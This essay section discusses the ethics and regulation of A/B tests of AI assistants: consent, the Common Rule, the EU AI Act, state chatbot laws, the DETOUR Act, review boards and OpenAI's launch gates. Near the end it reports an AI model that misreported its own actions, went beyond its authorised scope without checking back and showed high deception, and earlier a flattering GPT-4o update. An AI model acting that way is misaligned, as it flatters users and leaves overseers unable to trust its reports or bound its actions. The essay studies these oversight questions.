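Children generally can't give legally valid consent to research. US rules usually require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The exemption for brief, harmless behavioural studies applies only to adults. A 14-year-old's click on the terms of service is therefore even weaker evidence of consent than an adult's, and many parents won't know their child has an account.

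When a company tests flattery, persuasion or companionship on adults, it should keep children out. Since it can't be sure of everyone's age, it should also exclude accounts that probably belong to children. But if it never studies children, it will eventually give them a model tested only on adults. A reasonable compromise would be to test a variant on adults first, then invite families to try it if specialists expect it to be at least as good for children as the current model.

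Adults who can normally decide for themselves may be less able to in a crisis. Someone who is manic may eagerly agree to anything, and someone who is suicidal can't be expected to study a consent form carefully. US rules require extra safeguards for people with impaired decision-making capacity, but a company often can't tell which users these are when a test begins. A person may also be well when they agree and become ill later.

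Standing consent could include an instruction for that situation. When people join, the company would ask whether it may watch for signs of a crisis, and promise to return them to the safest available model if it sees any. Velez and colleagues built something similar into their experiment, with instant alerts about sensitive or unsafe conversations so that staff could respond. The company would still have to limit what a variant may say to people whose crisis it misses.

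Excluding people in crisis from every test would also have a drawback, because assistants already talk to them and could do it better. Suppose clinicians disagree about whether an assistant should give a suicidal user a helpline number immediately or ask a few questions first. The comparison may be in equipoise, but the risk is more than minimal, so a US board could not waive consent under the rules above. The company could start by asking clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis to judge sample conversations. It could then invite adults who are currently well to agree in advance that the assistant may use either approach if they ever need help.

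## Who would review the tests

Somebody has to decide whether experts really disagree about which variant is better, whether the stopping rule is strict enough and whether the company may skip consent. In a US drug trial, an ethics review board has to approve the plan before the first patient enrols. If anyone makes these decisions in an A/B test, it is usually the team that wants the result.

### Why US research rules miss most A/B tests

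Researchers call the main US rules for research on people the Common Rule, because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. The opening clause, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *To what does this policy apply?*, limits the rule to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and the Department of Health and Human Services uses the same wording. A company that pays for its own test of an assistant normally has no such link to the government.

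The activity also has to count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Meyer explains in her chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018) that work to assure or improve a product's quality falls outside this definition. Most A/B tests therefore fall outside the Common Rule on two separate grounds, because no agency is involved and because the company only wants to know which version to keep.

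It is sensible to treat product improvement differently from basic research because the users who bear the risks usually get the benefits too. In basic research, most of the benefits go to other people later. But Meyer warns that some "improvements" only raise profits, and may even harm customers. She thinks time spent on Facebook is a reasonably good sign that people enjoy it, so a test that aims to increase it may benefit both users and the company. She also points out that people can want a second dessert while wishing they didn't. Someone may likewise enjoy an assistant's praise and still want honest advice, so a test of whether flattery brings people back has a weak claim to be quality improvement.

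Suppose two companies each compare a flattering variant with the current model, one to publish how flattery affects people's decisions and the other to choose which version to ship. Under this definition, only the first company is doing "research", although the users of both face the same risk.

The rules can still apply when a company works with a university. If federal money supports the study, or if the university applies the same rules to all of its research, the university's board has to review what its own researchers do. The partners can sometimes avoid this review by dividing the work. Facebook ran its emotion experiment itself, and Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review the project because Cornell's researcher had worked only with the results. The law professor James Grimmelmann calls the use of corporate partners to sidestep review "IRB laundering".

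Publication alone doesn't bring a privately funded test under the Common Rule. But a journal or conference may ask about ethics before accepting a paper, and Polonioli and colleagues think the prospect of rejection encourages researchers to behave well. That prospect has no effect on a company that never meant to publish, and it might lead other companies to withhold their results.

If a company says its chatbot treats depression, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regard the chatbot as a medical device. A trial of that claim would then generally need a review board's approval and participants' consent, whoever paid for it, though the board may be able to waive consent if the risk is minimal. A company that sells the same chatbot as "emotional support" may avoid these rules, even if its users are just as ill.

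### What European and state laws cover

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating live tests. As adopted in 2024, it exempts most testing that takes place before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a company may test certain high-risk systems on people before releasing them if it meets a list of conditions, including these:

- The company sends a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law rules out this kind of tacit approval.
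- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability receive appropriate protection.
- The company can reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.

Article 61 also requires people to give informed consent before the test starts, once they have learned its aims, its length and their right to refuse or leave without penalty.

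These two articles would not normally cover the warmer variant. They apply to listed uses, such as marking exams and screening job applicants, and a general assistant isn't usually on the list. They also concern tests done before a system goes on sale, whereas most A/B tests compare versions of a product people already use. They are still a useful precedent because they combine outside approval, a time limit and consent in one set of rules for live tests of AI.

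Article 5 of the Act bans harmful manipulation whether or not a system is high-risk. A variant that deceived people into seriously harmful decisions could break the law even in a test arm of 5,000 people. But a regulator would probably learn of the test only afterwards, and would then face Tappin's question of what those people would otherwise have decided.

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. For product tests, a company may try to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, in which case users have a right to object. Health information, which people often share with assistants, needs a stronger ground, such as explicit consent. The company must also assess the risks beforehand if its use of the data is likely to endanger people's rights. These rules protect users' information better than their judgement. For example,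 two variants may process the same messages and differ only in how readily they agree with the user.

In the United States, state legislatures have moved faster than Congress to regulate chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), found that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Most of the proposals include regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals, annual reports, and stricter protection for minors.

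Such laws set a minimum for every arm of a test. California requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take a break every three hours, so a company can't withhold the reminders from some of those users to see how much longer they talk. But none of the common provisions requires a company to justify a comparison or seek approval for it. Enforcement is also likely to be weak, because state attorneys general are responsible for it and JCOTS says they often lack staff and money.

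JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further by requiring companies to offer a default model with limited sycophancy and to submit emotional risk assessments and incident reports to the state's behavioural health department. The limit on the default model would be especially useful for A/B tests because it would apply to the control arm, which teams seldom think needs approval.

### The DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, a US bill first introduced in April 2019, would have regulated the experiments themselves. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), it would have banned large platforms from running behavioural or psychological experiments on users without informed consent, and accepting the terms of service would not have counted as consent. Platforms would also have had to set up an independent review board and disclose, at least quarterly,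 any experiments meant to promote "engagement or product conversion".

The bill returned in December 2021. According to a summary from Sen. John Thune (2021), one of its sponsors, it kept the ban on burying consent in a general contract, and the board would be internal to the company. The U.S. Senate text required a board for behavioural experiments "of any purpose". A company that found it had obtained consent improperly would have had two business days to obtain it properly. Otherwise, it would have had to delete the data or, if it couldn't, end the experiment. The bill died in committee, as recorded in LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021).

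A 2023 version, which did not become law either, would have applied to operators with more than 100 million authenticated users, according to BillTrack50. Its board would have had to approve covered research before it began and review it periodically while it ran, according to the definition in ETO AGORA's *DETOUR Act*. JCOTS summarises four newer federal bills on chatbots, one of which has passed the House. None of the summaries includes a review of experiments. The closest is the SAFE BOTs Act, which would order a four-year government study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on the subjects it covers.

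The DETOUR Act identified the right problem, but its scope was too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. The 2019 definition of an experiment included the study of "overt or observable actions". A click on a menu is an observable action, so a company might have needed consent to compare two menus. The threshold of 100 million users would have left out small companion apps, where users may be more attached and more vulnerable. Under the 2023 U.S. Senate text, the company itself designates the "independent" board.

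### Internal, external and mixed boards

Polonioli and colleagues compare boards inside companies with boards outside them, and recommend a mixture:

| Board | Conflict of interest | Speed | Ability to judge the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Serious, because members work for the company that profits | Could answer within hours | Knows the product and can see all the data |
| External | Smaller, but a company that pays a board can also replace it | Often slow | May know little about online experiments |
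| Mixed | Depends on whether outsiders can block a test | Could answer within days if outsiders are on call | Combines both kinds of knowledge |

Microsoft and Meta have set up internal review boards. Polonioli and colleagues doubt that such boards can be fully independent, and point out that Facebook's own reviewers approved the emotion experiment. One critic compared this to a fox guarding the henhouse. External boards can cause delays, and they may also lack the right expertise. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study which found that only 6% of review boards had adequate tools for considering internet research. A board used to cancer trials might check the wording of a consent form carefully but not ask how often the variant agrees with delusions.

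The proposed board would include employees and outside members, such as people from universities. The company might also have to publish the board's deliberations on request, or a list of its experiments with the reasons for each. To prevent delays, the internal members could approve a test alone if they all agreed and either the review had lasted more than a set number of months or the outside members weren't cooperating.

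This last provision could make the rest ineffective, because a company could wait until the deadline passed or describe an outsider who kept asking for more data as uncooperative. A deadline of months is also too long for a test that lasts a week. A better rule would give the board five working days and keep several outsiders on a rota, so that one person's holiday didn't delay the review. If a majority of the outsiders still objected to a risky test, or had not answered, the test would not start. The company could use the delay for offline work.

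Outside reviewers need some protection too. The company should appoint them for fixed terms and pay them the same whatever they decide. It could publish their objections after the variant launches or fails, when secrecy matters less.

Reviewers would also have to consider privacy, because finding out whether a variant harms people may mean reading their conversations. Users can object strongly to this, as Meyer's account of the note-taking company Evernote shows. In 2016, Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning. Names would be removed, and users could opt out. After complaints, the company quickly made the program opt-in. A company testing variants could use software to search all conversations for signs of harm, and ask users for permission before any employee reads their conversations.

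Raquel Benbunan-Fich, who studies online experiments, has suggested an independent body to hear users' complaints about them. Such a body would be a useful addition to a review board but a poor substitute for one, because people can't complain about a test they don't know they are in.

### Reviewing tests by risk

A board could not practically discuss every test. Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, according to Meyer, which is about 40 per working day. Even ten minutes on each would take a board almost seven hours a day. If 2% of the tests needed full review, the board would have 200 a year, or about four a week. AI companies may run fewer tests than a search engine, but they would still need some way to decide which ones get full review.

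Polonioli and colleagues would reserve boards for research with more than minimal risk. They also want particular care with "back-end" tests, which change an algorithm that users can't see rather than the layout of a page. This works for a social network but is of little help with an assistant, where almost any change to the model is a back-end change. It would be better to sort tests by what the change might do to people:

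| Class | Examples | Reviewer | Needed before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Menus, loading speed | The team itself, with a short checklist | Automatic limits on errors |
| Style | Shorter answers, a brisker tone | One trained reviewer from outside the team, within two days | Offline checks of accuracy and sycophancy |
| Sensitive | More agreement, persuasion, companionship, replies to people in crisis | The mixed board | Opinions from outside specialists, a plan for consent and a stopping rule |

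A team in a hurry will want to call its test routine, and it may also make an honest mistake. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be fairly subtle, and might well have put it in the style class. The company should therefore classify a variant by how it behaves as well as by what the team intended. If the variant agreed with noticeably more false statements than the current model on a standard set of offline prompts, the test would automatically go to the board.

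The board should review the finished candidate as well as each change in it, because changes that look harmless separately can combine badly, as they apparently did in the GPT-4o update. For the same reason, it should consider which other tests the same people are in. The board might approve two slightly friendlier changes separately as matters of style, but together they might make the model more like a companion.

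Random audits would discourage teams from choosing too low a class. Suppose 9,800 tests a year avoid the board, 20 of them wrongly. If the board audited a random 5%, or about 490 tests, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one of the 20. Most of the mistakes would still go undetected, but a team that knew it might have to explain its choice would probably take more care. The board could also audit more tests from teams with a poor record.

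When tests are sorted by risk, someone has to decide which ones count as risky, and some harmless tests will get a stricter review than they need. A company might reasonably complain that a five-day review of a slightly warmer greeting is absurd. The offline check would address much of this complaint, because a greeting that doesn't change how the model handles errors, delusions or attachment would go back to the style class within a day.

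### Launch gates at OpenAI

AI companies already have internal checks that can stop a model. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, but this promise applies to the final decision, which comes after the A/B test. A block at that point would protect the hundreds of millions of people who would otherwise have received the model, but not the people in the A/B test, who would already have used it.

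OpenAI also made a stronger promise in the same post, saying that hands-on checks should count for more before it made a model available to "any of our users". Read literally, that would also protect people in A/B tests. This would be an improvement on April 2025, when the Model Behavior team reportedly tried the flattering version only after the A/B test.

OpenAI has since shown that it will cancel a launch because of a model's behaviour. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what the model had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor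 in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. Internal tests revealed these faults, so OpenAI did not need to expose users to the model to find them.

However, a company can more easily reject a model for this kind of deception than for flattery. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports what it did to their files, but many like one that praises them and may use it more. The Astra decision is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI would block a flattering variant with excellent A/B results.

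Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that no private company should be making such decisions. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe to release. A government could hardly approve thousands of A/B tests as well, but it could require companies to keep records of the tests and could inspect a sample.

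Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, but the company's leaders, who also answer for its commercial success, decide whether to accept the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The committee could be a good place for a review board to take its disputes, since its members don't run the products, but it oversees whole models rather than everyday tests.

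OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, dividing a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety evaluations, and outside testers examine the most capable models. An A/B test gives a model to people outside the company, so it presumably belongs to the last stage. If so, people in the test of a new model would benefit from everything OpenAI does before a release.

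The protections at that last stage mainly target other dangers. After release, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI looks for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, illicit copying of its models or misbehaviour by the model. Someone who is slowly becoming dependent on a friendly variant fits none of these categories well. The company's fastest emergency control, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, covers research jobs. Restoring an old model for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is harder than stopping a job, but switching off a small test arm should be much quicker.

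OpenAI could protect people during a test by running sycophancy evaluations and expert trials before the A/B test, and letting a bad result block the test as well as the launch. Its behaviour gate would also have to cover changes that don't involve a new model, because a single added instruction could make an assistant more flattering, as one made Claude Code worse at coding.
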